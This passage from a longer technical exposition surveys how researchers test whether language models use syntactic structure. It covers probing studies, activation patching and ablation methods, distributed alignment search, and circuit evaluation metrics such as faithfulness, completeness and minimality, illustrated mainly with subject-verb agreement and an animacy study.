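If models rely on the trees that probes recover, models with more accurate trees should make fewer grammatical mistakes. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this on 32 openly available models with up to 8 billion parameters, including versions of GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 3. They trained the structural probe, a variant of it, and a third probe that predicts which word governs each word.

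They measured grammatical performance with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 English minimal pairs, such as "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla".

A model with better vectors in general might do well on both measures even if the measures weren't directly connected. Agarwal and colleagues therefore added a control probe with a task unrelated to syntax. It predicts how far apart two words of the same part of speech are in GloVe, a set of word vectors that don't depend on context.

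Across the whole benchmark, the structural probe's score accounted for 4.9% of the variation in accuracy between models after a standard correction for chance, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.117). For subject-verb agreement the figure was 0.7%, and models with better trees did slightly worse. The other two probes predicted accuracy no better overall.

The one exception was anaphor agreement, as in "Many girls insulted themselves" rather than "herself". The structural probe accounted for 26.8% of the variation there and its variant for 36.4%, both statistically significant. However, the control probe also correlated significantly with one category, irregular verb forms such as "broke" and "broken", although its task had nothing to do with syntax. A single correlation among so many tests is therefore weak evidence that models use the trees.

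Agarwal and colleagues also checked individual sentences. In four difficult sets, two on agreement and two on filler-gap dependencies, they tested whether the probe recovered the relevant link, such as the one between subject and verb. In three of the sets, for most models, the probe and the model succeeded or failed together on only 40–60% of pairs, compared with 50% for two unrelated coin tosses. When they compared whole trees, at least five models had significantly better trees for the pairs those models got right in only 8 of the 67 sets.

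These results undermine the use of a probe score as a measure of grammatical ability, but they don't show that models ignore syntactic information. With 32 models, a relationship has to account for about 12% of the variation to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the study could have missed a weak one. The probes also tested for whole trees, while an agreement circuit may need only the subject's number in the right place. Agarwal and colleagues did not alter any vectors, but they mention that Tucker and colleagues did so in 2021, using probes to choose the changes. The models' predictions sometimes shifted as expected, but not reliably across models and probes.

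### The balance of the evidence

Most research on syntax in transformers is observational. In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 articles that had appeared by the end of July 2025. The review's main percentages have different denominators.

| Finding | Share of |
|---|---|
| 85% recovered syntactic information | 147 studies that used probes |
| 79% found clear evidence of syntactic knowledge | 140 mechanistic papers |
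| 19% interventional, 81% purely observational | Methods across the whole review |
| 69% tested only English, 91% included English | All 337 articles |
| 30% BERT, 58% BERT and its variants | 609 uses of a model, counting each model once per study |

The first two groups overlap, because the 147 studies include mechanistic papers that also used probes. "Mechanistic" here covers any study of a model's internal workings, and the most common techniques in the 140 papers were probing and tests of the model's output. Far fewer than 140 papers have therefore traced a syntactic circuit. The review doesn't specify whether the 19% is a share of papers or of separate uses of a method.

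Graichen and colleagues caution that the 85% may partly reflect a tendency to publish positive results. They also found that probing succeeded about equally often for every grammatical phenomenon, whereas the models' performance varied. On BLiMP, the median accuracy was above 85% for each kind of agreement but below 75% for negative polarity items and islands. If successful probing meant that a model could use the information, probing success should vary more closely with performance. The mismatch fits the results of Agarwal and colleagues.

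The focus on BERT is a limitation for research on circuits, because a head that BERT uses to link a subject to a later verb may have no counterpart in left-to-right models such as GPT-2 or Pythia. Of the studies in the review, 59% examined only models that, like BERT, read in both directions, and 28% examined only models that read from left to right. The focus on English is also a limitation, since English verbs show agreement in few of their forms.

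Probing has become less common. The number of probing studies on BERT-like models fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023, after Belinkov published an influential critique of the method.

### Using observation to choose candidates

Observation is still a useful way to decide where to look because it takes little compute. A researcher can record every head's attention in a single run and shortlist those that attend from the position before the verb to the subject. Very low attention is also informative, because a head that puts almost no weight on "keys" can copy very little directly from it, unless its output-value matrix greatly amplifies what it reads. The head might still pick up the subject's number from another word, such as "to", if an earlier head had put it there.

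Some evidence suggests that shortlists of this kind find useful heads. In 2019 Voita and colleagues identified heads in translation models that followed syntactic relations or attended to fixed positions or rare words. They removed many of the models' heads without much loss of quality. Clark and colleagues note that the important heads that remained tended to have a recognisable behaviour.

Probes can help narrow down which layers to search. Graichen and colleagues checked where probes worked best in 56 studies, and it was most often in the middle layers. For agreement, a researcher could train a probe at the position of "cabinet" to detect the subject's number, using sentences in which the two nouns vary independently in number. If the probe is no better than chance after layer 5 but 95% accurate after layer 6, the heads in layer 6 are good candidates for transport heads. In Pythia-1b,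 that would reduce the candidates from 128 heads to eight. The right head could still be in an earlier layer, because the MLP in layer 6 might only have converted the information into a form that the probe can read. Activation patching, which replaces a head's output with its output on another sentence, can test the candidates one at a time.

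## Evidence from interventions on single parts of a model

To test whether a model uses a part identified through attention weights or probes, researchers change that part's activation during a run and measure the effect on the model's prediction.

### Activation patching on one pair of sentences

Suppose a researcher suspects that a certain attention head brings the subject's number to "cabinet". Testing this by activation patching takes one minimal pair and three runs:

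1. In the clean run, the model processes "The keys to the cabinet". The researcher saves the head's output at "cabinet" and records the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". Suppose the difference is +3.5, which is close to the average margin that Yao and colleagues measured in Pythia-1b.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes "The key to the cabinet", and the difference is −3.5.
3. In the patched run, the model processes "The key to the cabinet" again, but the researcher overwrites the head's output at "cabinet" with the saved one. The later layers then compute their outputs as usual. Suppose the difference is now −0.7.

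The patch moved the difference by 2.8 points, which is 40% of the 7-point gap between the two sentences. The rest of the input to the later layers still comes from the singular sentence, so the head's output probably contains information about grammatical number that those layers use. The researcher can then repeat the test for every head, MLP and position.

This version restores part of a corrupted run. The experiment can also go the other way and corrupt part of a clean run, by inserting the singular output into the plural sentence. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that restoring a part tests whether it is sufficient to bring a behaviour back, while corrupting it tests whether it is necessary to maintain the behaviour. The two can give different answers if several parts work together. Suppose two heads supply the plural signal:

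| How the heads combine | Corrupt one head in the plural sentence | Restore one head in the singular sentence |
|---|---|---|
| "Are" needs both heads | The model loses "are", so the test finds the head | Nothing changes, so the test misses the head |
| Either head is enough for "are" | Nothing changes, so the test misses the head | The model switches to "are", so the test finds the head |

Both sentences in an agreement pair are grammatical, so the researcher chooses which one to call clean. Inserting a plural activation into the singular sentence restores "are" but also corrupts "is", so it makes sense to run the swap in both directions and report how far the preference moves.

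Heimersheim and Nanda prefer to measure effects by the logit difference. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a word's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. But the logit difference can also mislead, because a patch that merely damages the model may push the difference towards zero. In the example, a rise from −3.5 to 0 would look like a 50% restoration even if the patch contained no information about grammatical number. Checking the logits of "are" and "is" separately helps catch such cases.

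### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

Ablation removes a part's information by replacing its activation with zero, its average over many sentences, or its value on another sentence. The last option, called resampling, is the same operation as corrupting a clean run.

Suppose a head writes 6 along some direction when the subject is plural and 4 when it is singular, and the later layers have learned to tell these values apart. In a plural sentence, the three ablations have these effects:

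| Ablation | New value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | A value that the head never produces |
| Mean | 5 | No information about number, but perhaps also a value that never occurs |
| Resampling from the singular sentence | 4 | The head's normal value for a singular subject |

Zero has no special meaning for most parts of a model. If a later MLP treats any value below 5 as singular, it will respond to 0 as if the subject were singular, so zeroing the head introduces false information. Zero is also far outside the range the later layers were trained on, so their response to it may reveal little about how they normally work. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend resampling over zeroing in most situations, partly because it tends to keep the model closer to its normal range. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different methods of corrupting the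 input can also lead to different conclusions, and recommended swapping tokens.

The methods also differ in how much they should change the logit difference when they fully succeed. A mean ablation that removes all information about the subject's number should lower it from 3.5 to about 0, while resampling that replaces all of that information should lower it to −3.5.

Zeroing a head removes everything the head contributes, which may include information unrelated to agreement. Resampling from a minimal pair is more precise because it changes only what differs between the two sentences, but for the same reason it can't find parts that behave the same way in both. A head that marks "cabinet" as part of a prepositional phrase would have much the same output whether the subject is "key" or "keys". Swapping that output would change almost nothing, even if the model needs the mark to ignore "cabinet".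 To find such a head, researchers would need to ablate it or use a pair of sentences that differ in structure.

### Number units in a recurrent network

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, used zero ablation to find out how an LSTM with two layers of 650 units handles agreement. They set each unit to zero in turn and tested the network on sentences such as "The boys near the car greet the guy", with 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns.

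The two units that stood out were unit 776, which mattered only for plural subjects, and unit 988, which mattered only for singular ones. A dash means that accuracy fell by less than 10 percentage points.

| Subject and distractor | Intact network | Unit 776 set to zero | Unit 988 set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural, singular ("boys near the car") | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |
| Singular, plural ("boy near the cars") | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |
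| Plural, plural ("boys near the cars") | 99.0% | 78.3% | – |
| Singular, singular ("boy near the car") | 99.2% | – | – |

These were the only units whose removal consistently reduced accuracy to about the 50% expected from guessing when the nouns differed in number.

Lakretz and colleagues could also explain how the units worked. An LSTM unit updates a stored value at every word:

new value = *f* × old value + *i* × candidate value

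The forget gate *f* and the input gate *i* both lie between 0 and 1. A unit can retain the subject's number past a distractor only if *f* stays close to 1 and *i* stays close to 0 until the verb. The two number units followed this pattern.

Another unit, number 1150, appears to control the gates. Its activity rises after the subject, stays high until the main verb even when a relative clause with its own verb comes between them, and then drops. Its connections to the forget gates of the two number units are strongly positive (8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the average connection), and those to their input gates are strongly negative (16.2 and 7.2 below it). Its activity therefore pushes *f* towards 1 and *i* towards 0, which protects the stored number.

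The evidence for this syntax unit is less direct than for the number units. Lakretz and colleagues found it by looking for units whose activity predicted how deeply each word was nested in the sentence's structure. Zeroing all such units together harmed agreement across an intervening noun more than zeroing random groups of the same size. Zeroing unit 1150 alone did not have the large effect of zeroing a number unit, so the evidence for its role comes mainly from its activity and weights.

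The result showed that a network trained only to predict words can develop a small, readable circuit for agreement. This circuit does not carry over directly to transformers, because an LSTM can hold the subject's number in one unit as it processes the sentence, while a transformer has to copy it from one position to another.

### Direct and indirect effects in transformers

For transformers, researchers borrowed a method from medical statistics called causal mediation analysis. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, explain it with a drug that gives patients headaches. The patients take aspirin, which also affects their health, so some of the drug's effect comes through the aspirin. In a language model, a change to the input corresponds to the drug, and an internal part, called the mediator, corresponds to the aspirin. There are three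 effects to measure:

- The total effect is the change in the output when the input changes and every part responds.
- The direct effect is the change when the input changes but the mediator keeps its old value.
- The indirect effect is the change when the input stays the same but the mediator takes the value it would have had with the changed input.

Measuring an indirect effect is therefore a form of activation patching.

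In a study of gender bias, Vig and colleagues found that GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4% after "The nurse said that", a ratio of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. They defined the total effect of this change as the second ratio divided by the first, minus 1, which is about 93.

Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, applied the method to agreement. For a sentence beginning, let *y* be the probability of the wrong verb form divided by that of the right one. Swapping the subject's number makes the wrong form right, and the effects are

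total effect = *y*(subject swapped) / *y*(original) − 1

indirect effect = *y*(original sentence, one part swapped) / *y*(original) − 1

If the model makes the right form 50 times as probable as the wrong one in both sentences, *y* goes from 1/50 to 50 and the total effect is 2,499. A part with an indirect effect of 1 doubles *y* from 1/50 to 1/25, which is far too little to change the model's choice.

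Finlayson and colleagues tested five sizes of GPT-2 and two other transformers, Transformer-XL and XLNet, on six sentence structures with 300 beginnings each. When the verb came right after the subject, GPT-2's total effects were between 1,000 and 5,000, depending on model size. Putting a prepositional phrase or relative clause between the subject and verb reduced the effects, while putting adverbs there increased them. Larger models did not consistently have larger effects. The effects are averages of ratios, so a few sentences with very confident predictions can strongly influence them.

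The indirect effects of single neurons followed two patterns. Finlayson and colleagues used "neuron" to mean an entry in a layer's vector (768 per layer in GPT-2 small), not an entry in an MLP's longer list. They averaged the largest 5% of effects in each layer. When the verb directly followed its subject, this average grew steadily towards the top of the model. When anything separated them, even one adverb, it peaked in the first layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the top. Transformer-XL showed the same two patterns. XLNet, whose training presents words in many different orders, showed a single pattern for all structures.

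Finlayson and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 and Transformer-XL use two mechanisms for agreement, one of them only when the subject and verb are adjacent. The patterns across layers fit this conclusion but don't prove it. In "The athlete confuses", the model predicts the verb from the vector at the subject itself, so no attention head has to move the subject's number to another position. That alone could produce a different pattern across layers, even if the model used the same parts in both cases to recognise the subject's number and choose the verb. The most important neurons also overlapped between sentence structures, generally more when the structures were similar.

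Their results for attention heads depended heavily on the type of intervention. In GPT-2 small, giving a head the output it would have had with the other subject produced positive and negative effects that roughly cancelled out for most structures. Setting heads to zero gave more consistent results, and one head in the first layer always had a strong effect. This head always attends to the second word, which is the subject in most of the test sentences. But zeroing the head removes everything it copies from that word, so the result doesn't show that the head passes on the subject's number.

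### Learning which direction to swap

Patching single neurons works poorly if the model encodes grammatical number along a direction that involves many neurons. Swapping one neuron's value changes only a small part of the signal, while swapping the whole activation vector also changes everything else it encodes. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns which direction to swap.

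Let b be a part's vector on the sentence being processed (the base), s its vector on the other sentence (the source), and a a direction of length 1. The swap replaces b with

b + (s·a − b·a) a

For example, let b = (1, −2) for a singular subject, s = (3, −1) for a plural one, and a = (0.6, 0.8). The base vector b has a component of −1 along a, and the source vector s has a component of +1. The new vector is (1, −2) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.2, −0.4). Its component along a is +1, and its component at right angles to a is unchanged.

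DAS starts from a random direction and adjusts it by gradient descent, without changing the model's weights, so that the swap makes the source sentence's verb as probable as possible. The method can also swap several directions at once, but the researcher has to choose how many. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) presented a version that learns the number too.

In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) compared DAS with other ways of choosing a direction on 29 grammatical tasks, using Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They learned a separate direction for each layer and position from 400 examples and tested it on 100 others. They measured the change in the logit difference between the two possible next words, took the largest effect at any position in each layer, and averaged these effects over the layers.

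DAS has an unfair advantage in this comparison because it is the only one of these methods that directly optimises the model's output. It might create a new link between a vector and a word instead of finding one the model uses. To control for this, Arora and colleagues replaced the correct next words with arbitrary ones, "dog" for one class of sentences and "give" for the other, and subtracted the effect on these words. The table shows the results for Pythia-1b on agreement across a prepositional phrase, as in "The guard behind the managers is".

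| Swap | Effect | Effect minus control |
|---|---|---|
| Direction learned by DAS | 5.81 | 4.74 |
| Direction learned by a probe | 4.78 | 6.26 |
| Difference between the average singular and plural vectors | 3.86 | 5.00 |
| Whole vector | 4.91 | 6.27 |
| Random direction | 0.03 | 0.05 |

DAS had the largest effect before the correction but not after it. For the probe and the whole vector, the corrected figure is higher because the swap shifted "dog" and "give" slightly the wrong way. Across all 29 tasks in Pythia-1b, the correction lowered DAS's average effect from 10.74 to 3.34 and raised the probe's from 3.66 to 4.24, which put the probe ahead. DAS even found effects in a newly initialised model. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, found that it can also overfit to the vocabulary of its training sentences.

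The probe gives the stronger evidence that number is held compactly, because its training does not involve the model's verb predictions. Swapping its single direction had 97% of the effect of swapping all 2,048 entries. Swapping one direction also had nearly the same effect as swapping all the entries in one of the tasks on negative polarity items (4.33 against 4.41) and one on filler-gap dependencies (6.23 against 6.22). In each layer, these properties seem to lie largely along one direction, as the theory of transport heads often assumes. The results also show that a probe can find a direction that the model uses.

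Arora and colleagues also mapped where the swaps had an effect. In "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed", "no" allows the sentence to continue with "any". In Pythia-1b, this information moves from "no" to "that" in the early layers, to "has" in the middle layers and to "landed" in the later ones. Filler-gap information also passes through several positions. This suggests that a chain of heads moves the information, rather than one head copying it directly from the source to the end. But the experiment swapped vectors in the residual stream, so it doesn't identify the heads.

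Swapping part of a vector can also take a model outside its normal range, even when both vectors come from real sentences. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with vectors that fill a disc of radius *r*. Taking one coordinate from the point (*r*, 0) and the other from (0, *r*) gives (*r*, *r*), which is about 41% further from the centre than the edge of the disc. They found that three common methods, including a version of DAS, produce such out-of-range vectors in practice. These are harmless if the later layers don't respond to them. But they can activate a pathway that ordinary sentences never use, and the prediction may then change as the researcher expected, but for the wrong reason.

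### Routes and backup parts

If patching a head at "cabinet" changes the verb, the head's output matters there, but the subject's number could have reached the head directly from "keys" or through "to". The route from the head to the verb is equally uncertain. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two arrangements that look the same when researchers patch one part at a time. In one, part A affects the output only through part B. In the other, A affects the output directly, and B also receives A's output and strengthens or weakens the signal. Researchers can distinguish the two with path patching, which changes only what one part receives from another.

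Effects measured one at a time may also fail to predict what happens when two parts change together. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, ask whether a head that adds 0.5 to a logit difference would still add 0.5 if an earlier head changed. Patching the earlier head lets the later one recompute its output, and patching the later head leaves the earlier one as it was. Neither experiment measures the later head's effect under the changed conditions. If A and B are the normal outputs of the earlier and later head, A′ and B′ their replacements, and *y* the logit difference, the missing quantity is

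[*y*(A′, B′) − *y*(A′, B)] − [*y*(A, B′) − *y*(A, B)]

Kadu and colleagues measured how much changing one attention head in GPT-2 small alters the effect of a later head, using the task of completing a sentence with "Mary" or "John". In the median run, the later head's effect changed by only 2.6% of its typical size, and a second experiment with 24 new prompts gave similarly small changes. For this pair, measuring each head separately was therefore a good guide. Kadu and colleagues regard the result as exploratory, and it may not hold for other circuits.

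A part can also matter more than its ablation suggests, because other parts may compensate. On the same task, ablating a head that copies the correct name causes backup heads to partly replace it. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which this compensation offset about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, ablating a head that normally adds 2 to the logit difference would lower the difference by only 0.6.

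Lakretz and colleagues found redundancy in their LSTM as well. Zeroing any single unit left agreement intact in simple sentences such as "The boy greets the guy", where the verb only has to match the most recent noun. Ten units encoded that noun's number, and zeroing them together reduced accuracy significantly more than zeroing random groups of ten.

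## The tests a proposed circuit has to pass

Patching and ablation give researchers a list of parts that each affect the choice of verb. The list may omit a backup part or include parts that the model doesn't need for agreement, and the listed parts may not produce the right verb on their own. Researchers check for these problems by testing the parts together.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

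Most of these tests go back to *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small that complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They judged this circuit by three criteria:

- **Faithfulness:** the circuit performs the task as well as the whole model does.
- **Completeness:** the circuit contains every part the model uses for the task.
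- **Minimality:** the circuit contains no part that is irrelevant to the task.

Researchers now usually express the first two as fractions. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, and Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, apply the same formulas to subject-verb agreement. Let m be the average logit difference between the right and the wrong verb. M is the whole model, C the circuit with everything else ablated, M∖C the model with the circuit ablated, and ∅ the model with every part ablated. Then

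faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

completeness = [m(M∖C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 and the fully ablated model's is 0. The circuit alone reaches 3.4, and the model without the circuit reaches 0.8. Faithfulness is then 3.4/4 = 0.85, and completeness is 0.8/4 = 0.2. A perfect circuit would have a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a lower completeness score is better, despite the name.

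The baseline m(∅) affects faithfulness when it isn't zero. Both research groups use mean ablation, and a model with every part set to its average has the same preference between "is" and "are" whatever the subject. In a test with equal numbers of singular and plural subjects, that preference favors the correct verb half the time, so m(∅) is about 0. In a test with only plural subjects, m(∅) might be 1, and the same circuit would have a faithfulness of (3.4 − 1)/(4 − 1) = 0.8.

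Neither score is enough on its own. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two separate routes to the answer, each sufficient alone. A circuit that contains only one route has a perfect faithfulness of 1, but its completeness score is 1 instead of the ideal 0, because the other route still works when the first is removed. If the model instead needs two heads at once and the proposed circuit contains only one, removing that head breaks the behaviour, so completeness is 0. But faithfulness is also 0, because the head can't do the task alone.

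Wang and colleagues' own test of completeness is stricter than the fraction. They remove the same set of parts, K, from the circuit and from the model, and require the difference

|m(C∖K) − m(M∖K)|

to be small for every K inside the circuit. The fraction covers only the case where K is the whole circuit, which can hide a backup. Suppose a circuit consists of neurons that recognise the subject's number and a head that transports it, while a second head outside the circuit takes over if the first one fails. Ablating the whole circuit leaves the second head nothing to transport, so the completeness score looks perfect. Ablating only the first head exposes the problem, because the model still picks the right verb and the circuit doesn't.

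The name circuit has backups of this kind. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the heads that normally copy "Mary" to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They added the backup heads to the circuit and tested it again. Because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, they tested only random subsets, groups of heads with the same function, and subsets found by searching for the worst case. The random subsets and the groups gave small differences, but the search found subsets with differences of up to 3.09, close to the model's full logit difference of 3.56.

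On faithfulness alone, a worse circuit would have scored better. The full circuit's logit difference was 0.46 away from the model's, a faithfulness of 87%. A simpler circuit, without the backup heads and some heads that work against the right answer, was only 0.1 away. But removing random subsets or functional groups of heads was enough to show that the simpler circuit was incomplete.

For minimality, Wang and colleagues look for a set K that makes each part *v* matter:

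|m(C∖(K ∪ {*v*})) − m(C∖K)|

should be large for at least one K. The set is necessary because of redundancy. If a circuit contains two routes that each suffice, removing a part of one changes nothing until the other is gone. Every head in the name circuit changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the model's total in some such test, which is a low bar.

All these scores depend on what the ablation removes. Wang and colleagues replaced activations with their averages over sentences built on the same template, which preserves whatever the template holds constant, such as the grammatical role of each position. If every test sentence is built like "The keys to the cabinet", later layers still receive the information that the second word is the subject. An agreement circuit could then be perfectly faithful even if the parts that identify the subject lie outside it.

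Researchers may also leave some layers out of the test. Marks and colleagues ablate parts only from layer 2 upwards, because the earliest layers mostly respond to specific words and the test sentences contain new ones. Their faithfulness scores therefore don't cover how the model first recognises a noun as singular or plural.

### Two meanings of "sufficient"

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, call a circuit sufficient if the model can still do the task with everything else ablated, a property also called faithfulness. Yao and colleagues use "sufficient" for a different experiment, in which they swap the circuit's activations between the two sentences of a minimal pair and leave the rest of the model running.

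They start from the agreement gap, G, which is the average logit difference between the verb that fits a sentence b and the verb that fits its partner s. If b is "The key to the cabinet" and s is "The keys to the cabinet", a positive gap favours "is" and a negative gap favours "are". The two scores are

necessity = [G(b) − G(b, circuit set to its average)] / G(b)

sufficiency = [G(b) − G(b, circuit taken from s)] / [G(b) − G(s)]

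Suppose the gap is 4 on b and −4 on s. If replacing the circuit's activations with their averages lowers the gap on b to 0.8, necessity is 3.2/4 = 0.8. The completeness score in the earlier example was 0.2, and the two scores always add up to 1 when the fully ablated model has a gap of 0. If swapping in the circuit's activations from s moves the gap on b to −2.8, sufficiency is 6.8/8 = 0.85. When the gaps on the two sentences are equal in size, the average preference flips from "is" to "are" once sufficiency passes 0.5.

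A circuit can be sufficient in one sense but not in the other. Swapping the output of a single transport head may flip the verb, because the rest of the model turns the new grammatical number into a verb form. If everything else were ablated, the same head would have no number to transport and nothing would read its output. The reverse can happen if the model has two redundant routes. Either route works alone, but if a researcher swaps only one, the other still raises the probability of the original verb, and the two effects may cancel out.

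Yao and colleagues chose the swap because the rest of the circuit is hard to identify when they test a single part. Their sufficiency scores therefore cannot be compared with the faithfulness scores of Marks and colleagues or Arora and colleagues.

### Statistical tests

The scores don't show how well a circuit must do to pass. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) turns the three criteria into statistical tests that compare a circuit with an ideal one.

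- **Equivalence:** on a random sentence, the circuit should be about as likely to score higher than the whole model as to score lower. Shi and colleagues allow a share between 40% and 60%.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the remaining model's scores should have no statistical relationship with the whole model's scores on the same sentences.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant edge. To find out how much an irrelevant edge matters, they add random paths to the circuit and remove edges from those.

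Equivalence is a much stricter test than faithfulness. Suppose a circuit's average score is 3.4 and the model's is 4, and the circuit scores a little below the model on nine sentences out of ten. The circuit keeps 85% of the model's performance but fails the equivalence test.

Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six known circuits, none of them for agreement. Two were synthetic, meaning that researchers had compiled a known program into a transformer's weights.

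| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two synthetic circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction, in a small transformer | fail | pass | pass |
| Variable names in Python documentation, in a small transformer | fail | fail | pass |
| "Mary" or "John", in GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |
| A later year, as in "from the year 1973 to the year 19…", in GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |

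Failures are more informative than passes, because a circuit passes if the data contain no significant evidence against it. A small sample therefore makes passing easier, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real defect. The failures on minimality were substantial. The researchers could remove about half the edges of the later-year circuit, and about 20% of the name circuit's, with little effect on faithfulness.

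The same circuits did well on an easier test, which required them to be more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits. The two GPT-2 circuits passed even when the random circuits contained 90% of the model's edges. So these circuits capture something specific about their tasks, although they are neither exact nor as small as they could be.

### Random controls, new sentences and steering

Random subgraphs are also a useful control for size. If a circuit with 10% of a model's edges reaches a faithfulness of 0.85, but random sets of the same size reach 0.8, finding the circuit has barely narrowed down which edges matter. Ablation tests need the same control, since removing any large set of parts may damage a model.

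A circuit may also be specific to the words used to find it. Arora and colleagues search for agreement circuits with 300 sentence pairs per template and score them on 40 others. Yao and colleagues search with 400 pairs containing a prepositional phrase and test on 192 others, then on other sentence structures and natural text from Wikipedia. Testing on new words shows whether the circuit depends on particular ones, such as "keys" and "cabinet", and testing on new structures shows whether it depends on the subject's position. Natural text varies in many ways at once, so a failure there is harder to trace to a cause.

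Researchers can also use a circuit to predict the model's mistakes. In Wang and colleagues' account, GPT-2 small finds the right name by ruling out the one that appears twice. It should therefore make more errors when both names appear twice, as when "Mary had a good day" is inserted between the shopping trip and John's gift. Repeating "Mary" this way raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the share was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. Similarly, if a circuit for subject-verb agreement tracks the first noun, the model should wrongly choose a singular verb after "The guard's keys".

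In steering, a researcher sets part of the model to a chosen value, or adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, to push the output in a chosen direction. If a few neurons encode a plural subject, raising their activations should make the model favour "are" in any sentence. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) explains why successful steering is weak evidence about a mechanism. Steering can push activations outside their normal range, and it can work through a vector that has the same value on every ordinary sentence and so can't be how the model tells singular from plural.

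Researchers increasingly report several checks together. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents software that runs six checks on each circuit, because a faithfulness score depends on the type of ablation.

### The checks applied to animacy

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, applied most of these checks to one task involving animacy, the distinction between living beings and things. Animacy affects word order and other grammar in many languages. Their minimal pairs differ in the verb. "The victim was examined by the" should be followed by a person, and "The victim was blinded by the" by an inanimate cause. The score is the average logit of more than 400 nouns for people minus the average logit of a similar number of inanimate nouns.

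They studied GPT-2 small and three newer models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. For each model, they kept only the pairs it got right, between 45% and 50% of the 9,532 pairs, so the results don't cover the models' errors. They used 500 of the kept pairs to search for a circuit and tested it on the rest.

The circuit for each model was the smallest one they found with a faithfulness of at least 85%. In Qwen 3 4B this took 1.74% of the edges, and in the other models 7–13%. Punzo and colleagues then ran four checks on these circuits:

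- **Random edges:** random circuits of the same size were 86 to 94 percentage points less faithful.
- **Repeated searches:** three searches with different samples gave nearly the same circuits. The edges that any two had in common made up 80–100% of all the edges in either.
- **Necessity:** ablating only the 20 highest-ranked edges reduced faithfulness to between 0.01 and 0.06. No other set of 20 that they tried brought it below 0.58.
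- **Backups:** after deleting the whole circuit, they searched the remaining edges for another one. The best had a faithfulness of 0.0004.

The necessity result is less surprising than it looks, because the highest-ranked edges include the one from the input to the first MLP. Ablation here replaces an edge's value with the value from the partner sentence, so ablating this edge gives the MLP the other verb. Any circuit for this task has to read the verb somewhere, just as a test on agreement would show that the model needs to read the subject.

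The circuits did worse on new material. Punzo and colleagues tested them with new sentences from BLiMP, with names of people and things in place of the nouns in the score, and with both changes together. The table shows the circuit's accuracy, followed by the whole model's.

| Test | GPT-2 small | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New sentences | 95% / 85% | 70% / 92% | 91% / 89% | 33% / 84% |
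| Names instead of nouns | 69% / 100% | 83% / 100% | 89% / 100% | 79% / 100% |
| Both | 5% / 86% | 47% / 84% | 17% / 94% | 52% / 94% |

With both changes, every circuit performed far worse than its model. Qwen's circuit, the smallest, was 97% accurate on the original task but only 33% accurate on new sentences. Punzo and colleagues conclude that they found a circuit for animacy but not *the* circuit for it.

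### Interchange interventions

The tests so far check where a computation happens, so a circuit can pass them all without anyone knowing what it computes. Geiger and colleagues make this point about ablation, which can show that a model uses a concept but not how.

Causal abstraction is a framework for testing claims about how a circuit works. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm with named variables and matches each variable to a part of the network. For subject-verb agreement, the algorithm might have one variable, the subject's number, which determines the verb's form. The researcher might match that variable to a transport head's output at the word before the verb.

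An interchange intervention makes the same change in the network and the hypothesized algorithm. In the network, this is ordinary activation patching from a source sentence into a base sentence. In the algorithm, the variable takes the value it would have on the source sentence. If the hypothesis is right, the two outputs match. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the same verb in both.

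Because the algorithm predicts the result of every swap, researchers can test rival hypotheses against each other. The table shows the verb that each of three hypotheses predicts after the swap when the base sentence is "The key to the cabinet".

| Source sentence | Part holds the subject's number | Part holds the first noun's number | Part holds the nearest noun's number |
|---|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet | are | are | is |
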